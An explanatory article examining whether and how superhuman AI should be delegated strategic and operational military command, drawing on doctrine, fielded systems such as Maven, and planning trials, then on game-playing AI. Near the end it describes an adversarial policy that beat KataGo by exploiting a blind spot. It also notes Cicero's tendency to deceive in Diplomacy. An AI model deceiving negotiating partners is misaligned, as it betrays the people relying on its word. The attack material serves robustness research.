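# Delegating strategic and operational command decisions to superhuman AI

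## What does it mean to delegate command decisions to an AI?

Delegating command decisions to an AI means giving it authority over decisions that generals and heads of government have so far made themselves, such as whether a state should fight, where its armies go, and when they attack or stop. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, select and strike individual targets. A system that directs a campaign determines which battles happen, and one that advises a president may affect whether there is a war.

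Much of the interest in delegating command decisions to AI comes from the idea of a superhuman AI strategist, one that reliably gives better war plans or advice than the best human staffs. Leaders with such a system would have a reason to let it make decisions, or to keep the decisions in name and stop checking its advice. Armed forces already use AI for narrower parts of the work. The U.S. military, for example, uses a system called Maven to bring battlefield data together for commanders. What it would mean to hand over more depends on how commanders and their staffs divide the work now.

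### The levels of war

Officers sort the decisions of war into levels. At the tactical level, commanders plan and fight battles. At the operational level, they link battles into a campaign, deciding where forces go, in what order and when. At the strategic level, political leaders decide whether to fight, for what aims and with what share of national resources. An outline in Small Wars Journal also includes forming alliances at this level. For example, a company that seizes a bridge is fighting at the tactical level. Choosing to cross the river there, and to hold two divisions back until the bridge falls, is an operational decision. Deciding whether the province beyond the river is worth a war is a strategic one.

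The U.S. Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), treats the levels of war as conceptual, with no fixed boundaries, and some commanders work at more than one. (Maxwell (2025), in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, noted that the Army issued a new edition that month.) Some officers doubt the scheme altogether. *Levels of Failure* (LeFever, 2020) traced the operational level to a 1982 Army manual and argued that the three-level model relates national policy poorly to tactical action. These problems matter for delegation because an AI planner with authority over operational questions alone might send a column through a neutral country as the quickest way round a defended line, and so widen the war.

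### How a staff prepares a decision

In a large force, a staff of officers, with specialists in intelligence, supply and other fields, prepares the commander's decisions in a fixed sequence. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older manual, lists seven steps: receipt of the mission; mission analysis; the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action; and the production of orders. Each course of action is a complete option for carrying out the mission, and the commander chooses among those the staff prepares. It sets out which forces do what, in what order, and which stay in reserve.

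NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) describes much the same process. The staff works out what the mission requires, and the commander confirms that interpretation and sets the criteria for judging options. The staff then drafts rough courses of action, first for the enemy and then for its own side, and fixes or drops any of its own that fail a set of tests. Each option must be possible in the time and space available, offer likely gains that are worth the casualties, accomplish the mission, and differ enough from the others to give the commander a real choice. Officers then wargame the remaining options against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses. NATO treats wargames as a way to reveal risks and opportunities, and cautions that they neither validate nor invalidate an option.

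The staff compares the options and recommends the one with the best chance of success within the costs and risks that the commander will accept. The commander chooses using that recommendation and "their personal estimate, experience and judgement". The commander may accept the option, change it, merge it with another or ask for a new one, and should explain why. The staff then writes the detailed plan and the orders.

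The orders carry the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* quotes the Army's 1993 manual, which required officers two echelons below the issuing commander to understand the intent. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander’s Intent* explains that subordinates who know the purpose can depart from the plan and still serve that purpose when something unforeseen happens. Mission command, the doctrine of telling subordinates what to achieve and why and leaving them to decide how, depends on this.

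The commander thus shapes the result at several points before the final choice. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook for staffs, treats that involvement as necessary for the process to work. Software can remove the commander from those earlier points while still leaving the commander to sign the final decision.

### Early planning software

Programmers have automated pieces of staff work since the early 1990s. DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, reached U.S. Transportation Command in 1991, at the start of Operation Desert Storm. It scheduled the movement of troops and supplies and let planners check quickly whether a plan was logistically possible, but it did not decide what the troops should do on arrival. CADET, the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool, which a Pittsburgh company began developing in 1996, automated more of the planning. An officer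 entered the main activities of a brigade's course of action, and the software filled in the detailed tasks, assigned units and routes, estimated losses and predicted enemy reactions. In one test, a retired officer lightly edited its output, and nine serving officers graded the results blind alongside human work. The grades were statistically indistinguishable, though each human product took about 16 person-hours and each CADET version about 0.4. CADET only worked out the details of a human's plan, and only for a brigade, far below the scale of a campaign. Deep Green, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was meant to look further ahead while leaving the intent and the decision to the commander. According to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, it would turn a commander's sketch and spoken intent into a brigade-level course of action and then generate many possible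 outcomes, including ones that its users did not expect. USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008) gives the purpose as helping the commander to see when a plan is going awry and to prepare options in advance.

### A ladder of delegation

Engineers who study automation treat it as a matter of degree. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. A system might, for example, gather information by itself but leave the choice of action to a person. The AI's role in command decisions can be divided into six steps. In steps 1 to 4, the AI provides decision support, meaning that its output informs a human who still makes the decision. Steps 5 and 6 are delegation, in which the AI has the authority to decide, with or without a human veto.

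One command decision is whether to commit a theatre reserve, the force that the commander of a theatre of war holds back. Suppose the reserve is two armoured divisions. The enemy has broken the line in the north, a second enemy force is gathering in the south, and the divisions need three days to reach either place. If they go north, they cannot return in time to meet an attack in the south.

| Step | What the AI does | What the human still does |
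|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarises | Condenses reports from both sectors: losses, fuel, how long the northern line can hold, what the southern force seems to be preparing | Devises the options, weighs them and chooses; can go back to the original reports |
| 2. Generates options | Drafts courses of action: both divisions north, one north and one held, or both held while the northern line falls back | Sets the criteria, tests and wargames the options, adds any that are missing, and chooses |
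| 3. Ranks | Scores the options against the criteria and puts them in order | Decides how much each criterion counts, and may prefer the option in second place |
| 4. Recommends one | Advises sending both divisions north tonight | Forms a personal estimate, then accepts, alters or rejects the advice |
| 5. Acts unless vetoed | Issues the order at midnight unless the commander stops it | Has until midnight to find a reason to stop it |
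| 6. Acts alone | Sends the divisions and reports the move | Sets aims and limits beforehand; can withdraw the AI's authority afterwards, with the divisions already on the road |

Even the lowest step, summarizing information, influences the decision. If the summary describes the southern force as a feint, most commanders will send the reserve north regardless of the later steps.

The ranking at step 3 depends heavily on the weights. Suppose "both north" scores 9 out of 10 for saving the northern line and 2 for guarding the south, while "one north, one held" scores 5 and 7. If the north counts for 70 per cent of the total, "both north" wins by 6.9 to 5.6. If the two criteria count equally, it loses by 5.5 to 6.0. A commander who sees only the ranking cannot tell that it depends on how much the south matters.

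If the commander does nothing because they are asleep, busy or cut off, the divisions stay where they are at step 4 but move at step 5.

A commander can also use different steps for different decisions, letting an AI route fuel convoys on its own but only summarise reports on the reserve. Work on AI-assisted staffs has so far favoured the lower steps. *AI is about to reshape command structures*, an August 2025 Defense One article by a scholar and U.S. Army reserve officer, describes how his team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared designs for such a staff in scenarios that included a blockade and an invasion of Taiwan. The design that did best kept humans in the loop and had AI agents produce a menu of options for the commander to consider and refine, which is roughly step 2.

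### Deference

Deference means keeping the authority to decide but accepting the AI's recommendation without judging it independently. A commander at step 4 who reads "both divisions north tonight" and simply signs has deferred. The regulations still name the commander as the decider and the commander still signs the order, so formally the delegation is still at step 4. In practice the AI has decided, because the commander has not made the personal estimate that NATO expects commanders to bring to the staff's recommendation.

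Commanders have always relied on their staffs and do not rework the supply tables themselves, but they steer the process that leads to a staff's recommendation by confirming the reading of the mission, setting the criteria and reviewing the rough options. An AI that goes from reports to a recommendation in minutes can skip these steps. Designers could restore them, for instance by making the commander set the criteria first, though each step takes time. Urgency already shortens the human process. NATO, for example, lets a commander direct the staff to develop a single course of action when the situation requires immediate action.

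Automation also changes the work that remains, as Parasuraman and colleagues stressed. An officer who used to write plans and now reviews them has a different job and gets less practice at the old one. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a human-factors paper on pilot control, warned against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially where society still holds them responsible for the outcome. Pilots learn within seconds or minutes that something has gone wrong, but a commander may not learn it for days, which gives a lapse in monitoring more time to do harm. The reserve officer writing in Defense One similarly observed that many people without training let language models stand in for critical thinking.

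Deference is hard to detect from outside. In another trial of CADET, eight Army officers worked through two scenarios, and those using the software made only a few changes to what it produced. The researchers took this as a sign that the officers agreed with most of the plan. They may have agreed, but officers who had barely looked at the plan would also have made few changes. A better check would be to have commanders write down their own choice before they see the AI's, or to plant flawed recommendations in exercises and count how many the commanders catch.

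### What is different about the strategic level

According to the U.S. Army, engagements typically last minutes or hours and battles last days or months. An army at war fights many engagements, so it can quickly build a record of how well a tactical AI performs. A state fights few wars, each with its own enemy, terrain and allies. Feedback is also slow. The results of a national strategy may take years to appear, and the Army's manual describes war as so chaotic that the link between an action and its effect can be delayed or impossible to discern. The decision about the reserve falls in between. Within a couple of weeks the commander knows whether the north held, but never learns what would have happened if the divisions had stayed.

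Another difference is that a battalion commander receives the aim from above, such as taking a bridge, while choosing the aim is a large part of a cabinet's decision. The Army treats entering and ending armed conflict as a political matter. Ministers can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether a province is worth twenty thousand dead. An AI that forecast the deaths more accurately would improve their debate but not settle it. A cabinet's mistakes also affect everyone in the country and sometimes threaten its survival as a state, whereas an army can usually recover from a lost engagement.

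These differences make it hard to show that an AI strategist is superhuman, meaning that its plans achieve their aims more often, or with smaller losses, than plans from the best human staffs. Speed does not establish that, and neither does the approval of experts who read the plans. CADET produced staff products in about a fortieth of the time and earned equal marks, but the judges were grading documents, and a plan that reads well can still fail in battle. There are also too few wars to settle the question by comparing outcomes. Even if human plans succeeded half the time and the AI's succeeded 70 per cent of the time, an investigator would need about 93 wars fought on each kind of plan to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference). The evidence therefore has to come from substitutes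 such as games, simulations and exercises, and whoever makes the claim has to show that success in them carries over to war.

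## How much command work does AI already do?

As of late 2026, the U.S. military relies heavily on AI to find and rank targets but much less to plan campaigns. No public account describes an armed force that has given an AI authority over where its forces go in a war. The systems in the table below are at steps 1 to 4 of the ladder of delegation, except for a Chinese program that commands only simulated forces.

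| System | What it does | Step | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Combines battlefield data; finds and ranks targets | 1 to 3 | Official statements and press reports |
| Agent Network | Turns intelligence into options for commanders | 2 to 4 | Official announcement |
| GenAI.mil | Gives Pentagon staff general-purpose chatbots | Mostly 1 | Press accounts |
| Thunderforge | Helps theatre staffs draft and wargame plans | 2 | Official announcement and a vendor's claim |
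| Tools in the Nellis trial | Draft courses of action for air battle staffs | 2 | The Air Force's own trial |
| Chinese "AI commander" | Commands one side in computer wargames | 6, in simulation only | One newspaper's account of a Chinese paper |

### Maven in the Iran campaign

Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other reports into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). By September 2026 more than 100,000 people in the U.S. military were using it, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

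When the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, reports that U.S. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Officials have confirmed that Maven helped staffs plan and coordinate the strikes, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, but the details of Claude's part come from the press. The Wall Street Journal, cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), reported that Claude was used for intelligence assessments,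 target identification and simulating battle scenarios.

A system that ranks targets is working at step 3. It is much harder to establish whether commanders in Iran judged the ranking for themselves or deferred to it. The Clubic article *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Sankar was describing his own company's product, but if his figures are right, that person has an average of about 14 seconds per strike. Other people may check the targets before and after that person does.

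A strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed at least 123 children, by Bloomberg's count. Bloomberg reported that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Sankar disputed this and thought human error was likely, but deferred to an official report that had not yet appeared. He also said that Maven now uses models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Nvidia instead of Claude, which the Pentagon dropped after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use. Commanders therefore cannot assume that what they learned in March about the system's mistakes still holds.

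### Targets and campaigns

Target processing begins after someone has decided what to attack and why. The software finds launchers, command posts and factories, matches them to weapons, and ranks them by the value people have assigned to each type. A campaign planner must work out which combination of strikes, blockades and landings would make the enemy's leaders accept terms, what those leaders might do instead, and which forces to hold back for the following months. The targets in Iran included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence sites and 1,450 industrial sites. A staff could strike all of them on schedule and still have no effective response if the enemy closed a strait.

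Iran did roughly that. Nearly nine months into the war, it was still attacking U.S. forces in the region and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, Newsweek, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems serve mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. A commentary in Defense One (2026) made a similar criticism in the war's first weeks, arguing that nothing in how Maven was used connected the targets to overall war aims.

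The evidence does not fully support O'Connor's headline. Former officials told him that the systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, and there is no public evidence that an AI designed the campaign. The war shows that very fast targeting cannot replace a workable strategy, but it does not test how well an AI would devise one. In testimony to Congress in May, Stanley (2026) treated it as settled that AI-enabled warfare works and asked how to extend it to over three million users. That conclusion is reasonable for striking targets. By September, the Pentagon had also seen that it needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

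Some newer tools move closer to planning. The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. It uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of tasks without a prompt for each. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action, which would put them at step 4, and that they will first be used for decision-making and predictive targeting. Officials promise that people will keep every targeting decision and that testing will be rigorous. But Kane and Chaudhry found in August that the Pentagon had missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations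 of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network, and had not reported on their progress.

GenAI.mil is a more general service that gives the Pentagon's workforce access to commercial language models. War on the Rocks reported that the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to it in August 2026 for document-heavy planning and logistics work. Most of this is step 1 work, but the step depends on what each officer types, since an officer who can ask a chatbot to summarise a logistics report can also ask it which plan to choose.

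Thunderforge comes closest to the operational level. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, chose Scale AI to build a prototype with Anduril and Microsoft. The prototype was meant to combine language models, simulations and wargames among AI agents, and to help the Pacific and European commands with, in the unit's words, "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment" (Defense One, 2025). If the software does all that, it works on the same questions as a theatre commander's planners.

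There is little evidence of how well AI does command work. In October 2026 *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest on the site Newsroom America, relayed a Breaking Defense item saying that planning teams using AI had completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with output at least as good. The item credits the test to "a leading defense research organization" without naming it, and also describes an e-book by Scale AI, the vendor. Mission analysis is only the second of the U.S. Army's seven planning steps and comes before anyone drafts a course of action, so the result doesn't show whether the plans that followed were better.

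### How a language model drafts a course of action

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, given the text so far. To get a course of action, an officer or a program gives the model a prompt containing the mission, the commander's intent, the available units, a description of the map and the enemy, and often extracts from doctrine. The prompt also sets a format for the model to fill in, such as a list of units with a task, place and time for each. Because the prediction involves some chance, running the same prompt again produces a different plan, and a staff can collect several in a minute.

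Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the U.S. Army's research laboratory described an early system of this kind, COA-GPT, in 2024. The commander supplied the mission as text and images, the model returned courses of action within seconds, and the commander could then ask for changes in ordinary language. The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II and compared them with those of programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error. They reported that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster and adapted them more easily. However, the test covered only one engagement, and a commercial game is a crude model of combat. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) uses COA-GPT as a case study and warns against relying too much on numerical measures of success, as U.S. leaders did when they counted enemy dead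 in Vietnam.

A model can recommend a plan that sounds plausible but isn't feasible. Suppose the theatre reserve has two armoured divisions that could go north or stay to guard the south. A model might write that both should leave tonight and arrive in three days, a sentence that reads equally well whether or not they have the fuel to get there. Checking the plan requires calculating the fuel, road capacity and marching time, then considering what the enemy in the south would do in the meantime. A model may do the arithmetic correctly or may write a figure that merely looks right, so designers combine the model with other tools.

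*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a South Korean design for combining AI tools in the order a human staff works. A language model first reads the operation plan and extracts the mission. Other models combine photographs, video and text into an estimate of the terrain and the enemy, which the system uses to predict the enemy's likely courses of action. It then drafts its own side's options, tests them in wargames suited to the size of the unit, and recommends one. Park, Shim and Kim stress the importance of predicting the enemy correctly, because a wrong prediction leads to plans that fail.

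Park and colleagues propose a design but do not test it. They also note that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature any country's systems are.

Another method doesn't use a language model to write the plan. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations (2025)* describes software for ground combat that searches systematically for better starting positions and simulates the fight from each. It can show a commander the best option found so far while it keeps searching. Unlike a language model's draft, each option comes with a simulated result, but that result is only as good as the simulator. The paper also leaves open how commanders should work with the output.

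### The Nellis trial

The most widely quoted comparison of human and machine planners comes from a U.S. Air Force experiment in September 2025, the third in a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It took place in Las Vegas at a site of the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, a training squadron. Six companies and one in-house team brought software, and battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled navy ship.

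*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, reports that the software produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". The human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options passed. The figures come from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, and from Henley. Ohlund also called the tools "up to 90 percent faster", which would mean almost two minutes rather than under one.

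The Air Force judged the plans itself. Henley does not explain who scored them, what a plan had to do to pass, or how many plans the percentages cover. War on the Rocks describes a viable plan as one that could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. By that definition, a viable plan could still be a poor choice. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense mentions blind grading, which the CADET evaluation used two decades earlier.

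The comparison also favoured the software in several ways. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) set out most of them after an interview with Ohlund:

- The company behind the 97 per cent had prepared the data beforehand, cleaning the spreadsheets and rewriting the narrative documents so that its software could read them.
- The organisers deliberately took the human planners outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
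- The humans worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they normally use, and had about 20 pages of new material to absorb. The software had the same pages and forgot none of them.

The Air Force also created a statistical problem by reporting the best of several tools beside a single figure for the humans. Even if all the tools were equally good, one would score highest by chance.

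The tools were built in a two-week sprint, which makes the result a more impressive sign of what is possible but a less useful guide to what works in service. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", a good foundation that people still had to finish. Staff had to add weather to the exercise by hand because the simulation could not fully include it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's framework.

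The previous sprint went less smoothly. AI tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds while human staff wrote three in 16 minutes, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked, as Major General Robert Claude explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. In the same sprint, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to Air University, the Air Force's school for officers. A commander could not read each vendor's 300 or so solutions to a problem, so another program would have to choose which ones to show, and software that began at step 2 would then be doing step 3.

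In May 2026 the Air Force chained together three tools. One identified objects, a second matched them with forces and a third wrote courses of action. A battle manager told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that his team could now finish five or six taskings in the time one used to take. Ohlund said analysis of the data was continuing. Chaining makes an early mistake more serious, because the third program bases its plans on whatever the first one identified.

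All of these were problems for an air battle staff to solve within an hour. The trials are good evidence that software can quickly draft workable answers to tactical problems once someone has prepared the data. But a campaign lasts months, and much of its data is missing or false because the enemy tries to hide or falsify it.

### Staffs that plan with an AI assistant

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026, Military Strategy Magazine) describes two exercises at higher levels of command, held at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025. Both exercises used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network.

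The first, on 1 July, was a national security crisis exercise for Army officers training as strategists. The students had to develop U.S. policy after a Chinese cyber-attack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. Neither the students nor the model raised Taiwan, which the facilitator thought was an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model could not identify a factor that nobody had mentioned to it. The exercise supports only the weaker claim that the model did not make up for a gap in the students' thinking, since Wilcox and Metcalf do not describe anyone asking it what the group had overlooked.

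The second exercise, on 18 July, was a Pacific wargame for officers learning to staff a theatre army, the Army's headquarters for a whole region. The organisers at first discouraged one team from using the AI because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a plan. The plan ignored limits on resources but looked sound, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, the officers saw that they could not carry it out, and one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

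This is a small, clear case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Donovan was at step 4 at most, and the officers had full authority to reject its advice. They also knew enough to reject it, since they found the flaw themselves, but by then the first draft had shaped their thinking. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think a problem through before asking an AI about it.

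The authors call their evidence anecdotal, and two exercises are too few to show how often such failures happen. They also report that, in separate experiments with staff officers from the Army's command for North America, language models could not calculate reliably, truly reason about geography or remember more than a limited amount of text. Those findings concern models available by 2025, and the authors accept that the technology has moved on. The finding about the officer's deference is less likely to become outdated, because a better model would make fewer errors of the kind the team eventually caught, and so give officers fewer occasions to learn that they should check its work.

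### China's "AI commander"

In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built an "AI commander", citing a paper in a Chinese journal by a team under senior engineer Jia Chenxing. The program stands in for a senior commander in large computer wargames that involve all branches of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), because real ones are seldom free to play. The researchers could adjust its character, and they limited its memory so that it would forget things as a person does.

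Inside the game the program decides alone, which is step 6. Outside the game it has no authority, because the Communist Party reserves command of the armed forces for itself and the researchers kept the program in the laboratory. It was reportedly built to imitate a human commander, flaws included, and the newspaper's account does not show that it planned better than one. Staffs could use it as an opponent or a stand-in commander to rehearse far more campaigns than they otherwise would.

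Later reports describe AI decision support. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their system, built on the Chinese language model DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they thought would take human planners 48 hours. This is the developers' own claim, and it doesn't show whether the assessments were right. According to War on the Rocks, Chinese procurement documents present AI decision support partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in the PLA's officer corps. These documents show what the PLA wants to buy, and none of these reports establishes that a PLA headquarters has used such a system to plan a real operation.

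## Does superhuman play in strategy games predict superhuman military strategy?

The clearest cases of AI planning better than any human come from games. Programs have beaten the strongest human players of Go, chess and Stratego, and in 2026 a program did the same in Generals.io, an online wargame in which each side hides its army from the other. A machine can therefore learn to bluff, work out what an opponent is hiding, and accept a loss now for a larger gain later. It is much less certain that a machine could do this in war. Most of these programs learned by a method that needs exact rules, a fast simulator, a clear score and millions of repetitions, and war provides none of these in full.

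### How self-play works

In self-play, an AI improves by playing many games against copies of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this method to build AlphaZero. AlphaZero uses a neural network, a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable weights, which are set at random to begin with. Given a board position, the network produces a probability for each move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program uses the network to simulate 800 continuations and favours the moves that do best in these simulations.

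When the game ends, the program records the result as z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce two errors. The first is the squared difference between the result and the network's forecast, (z − v)². If the network gave v = 0.6 in a position and its side lost, the error is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56, whereas a forecast of −0.8 would have given an error of only 0.04. The second is the difference between the network's move probabilities and those produced by the search, so the network gradually learns to predict which moves a long search would find. The improved network then plays both sides of the next games, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours.

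### Does war meet the conditions?

AlphaZero's designers gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the position after each sequence of moves and to score finished games. Parts of war have rules of this kind. A tank division burns a roughly known amount of fuel per kilometre, and a road carries only so many vehicles an hour. But nobody can list everything an enemy may do next. A garrison may surrender without fighting, a neutral state may close its airspace, and a government may fall halfway through a campaign.

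Generals.io meets the second requirement, a fast and accurate simulator, far better than war does. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a simulator that runs 42.8 million turns a second on one graphics chip. Training games lasted about 730 turns, so this is about 58,000 games a second, not counting the time the network needs to choose its moves. In a replay of 10,000 games that people had played online, the simulator matched the real game on every square of every turn. A military staff cannot check a campaign simulator this way, because the record of a war contains only one course of events and omits much of what each side knew and intended.

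Generals.io also has a simple score: the player who captures the other's base gets +1 and the loser gets −1. The program could not learn from this score at first, because a player making random moves hardly ever reaches the enemy base. Straka and colleagues solved this by starting with the bases two to six steps apart and moving them further apart as the program improved. In war, people dispute the score itself. Ministers can disagree about how many lives a province is worth, and a simulator's designers would have to choose a number before training began.

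A system that learned Stratego in 2025 played 163 million games in a week. Armed forces can run that many battles only in a simulator. An AI trained there becomes very good at the simulator, but how well it does in war depends on how realistic the simulator is.

### The record, from Go to Diplomacy

Go and chess are the strategy games least like war, since both players see the whole board. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned from human games before improving through self-play, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1. In the second game it played Move 37, which Go masters at first thought was a mistake but which proved pivotal. A year later, AlphaZero learned without human games. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish, then a leading chess program, and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 60–40.

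StarCraft II, a video game, adds hidden units, an economy to run and thousands of decisions in about ten minutes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar, playing anonymously online, placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. That does not mean it could beat every professional. AlphaStar won 61 of its last 90 ranked games, and Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

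Plain self-play was not enough for StarCraft. A program that learns to beat its current self can cycle through the same strategies, as a rock-paper-scissors player might switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. DeepMind addressed this by training a league of almost 900 versions of its programs, some of which existed only to find flaws in the main ones. It also had each program begin by imitating human games, and penalized it for moving too far from human play. In a simplified test, a version without human data was rated 149, compared with 1,540 for the full system, on a scale where a player that never acts scores zero.

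In Stratego, a board wargame, each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, which can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which played at the level of human experts. DeepNash ranked third on the Gravon games platform, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues reported the first superhuman result. Their program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

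Much as a careful military staff would, Ataraxos uses what it has seen to generate many plausible guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces, tests each candidate move against all of them, and prefers moves that do well on average. Another program, Obscuro, beat the top-ranked player of Fog of War chess, a version in which each side sees only part of the board, by 16 games to 4. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) covers the match in full.

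Generals.io looks more like a campaign. Players grow armies from the land they hold, choose when to expand and when to mass for an attack, and can send a force through the fog to strike an undefended base. Over two months, the program of Straka and colleagues came first in all ten weekly rankings, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It learned without human games or extra rewards for intermediate steps such as taking land. Part of its network appears to track the location of the enemy base. After the armies had met but before the base was visible, that part's estimate was within one small block of the right place on 79 per cent of turns, compared with 12 per cent for random guessing.

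Still, the game gives each player an exact count of the enemy's total army and land, which no intelligence service can guarantee. The board is at most 23 by 23 squares, and all the results come from two-player games.

In Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe before 1914, seven players negotiate in private and can break their promises. Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, played 40 games in an online league in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game, which is very good but not superhuman. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of how language models behave as leaders in nuclear crises, describes the negotiation in this line of work as impressive and the tendency to deceive as troubling.

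Cicero's designers used human games because Cicero had to cooperate with people. A year earlier, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta had reached superhuman strength through self-play in a two-player version of Diplomacy without messages. In the full seven-player game, their self-taught program's style fitted badly with players that had learned from humans, and the researchers concluded that self-play alone might not be enough. In the two-player game, one side's gain is the other's loss and there are no allies to work with, whereas war often involves allies and neutrals, and both sides can lose.

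### The attack on KataGo

In theory, an idealised form of self-play in a two-player game arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real programs only approximate this, and researchers have measured how large the gap can be. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the weights.

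The attacker was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won 72 per cent even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. Yet the attacker played Go so badly that amateurs could easily beat it. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe until the attacker captured it. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

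KataGo's developer then added examples of the trick to its training, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others:

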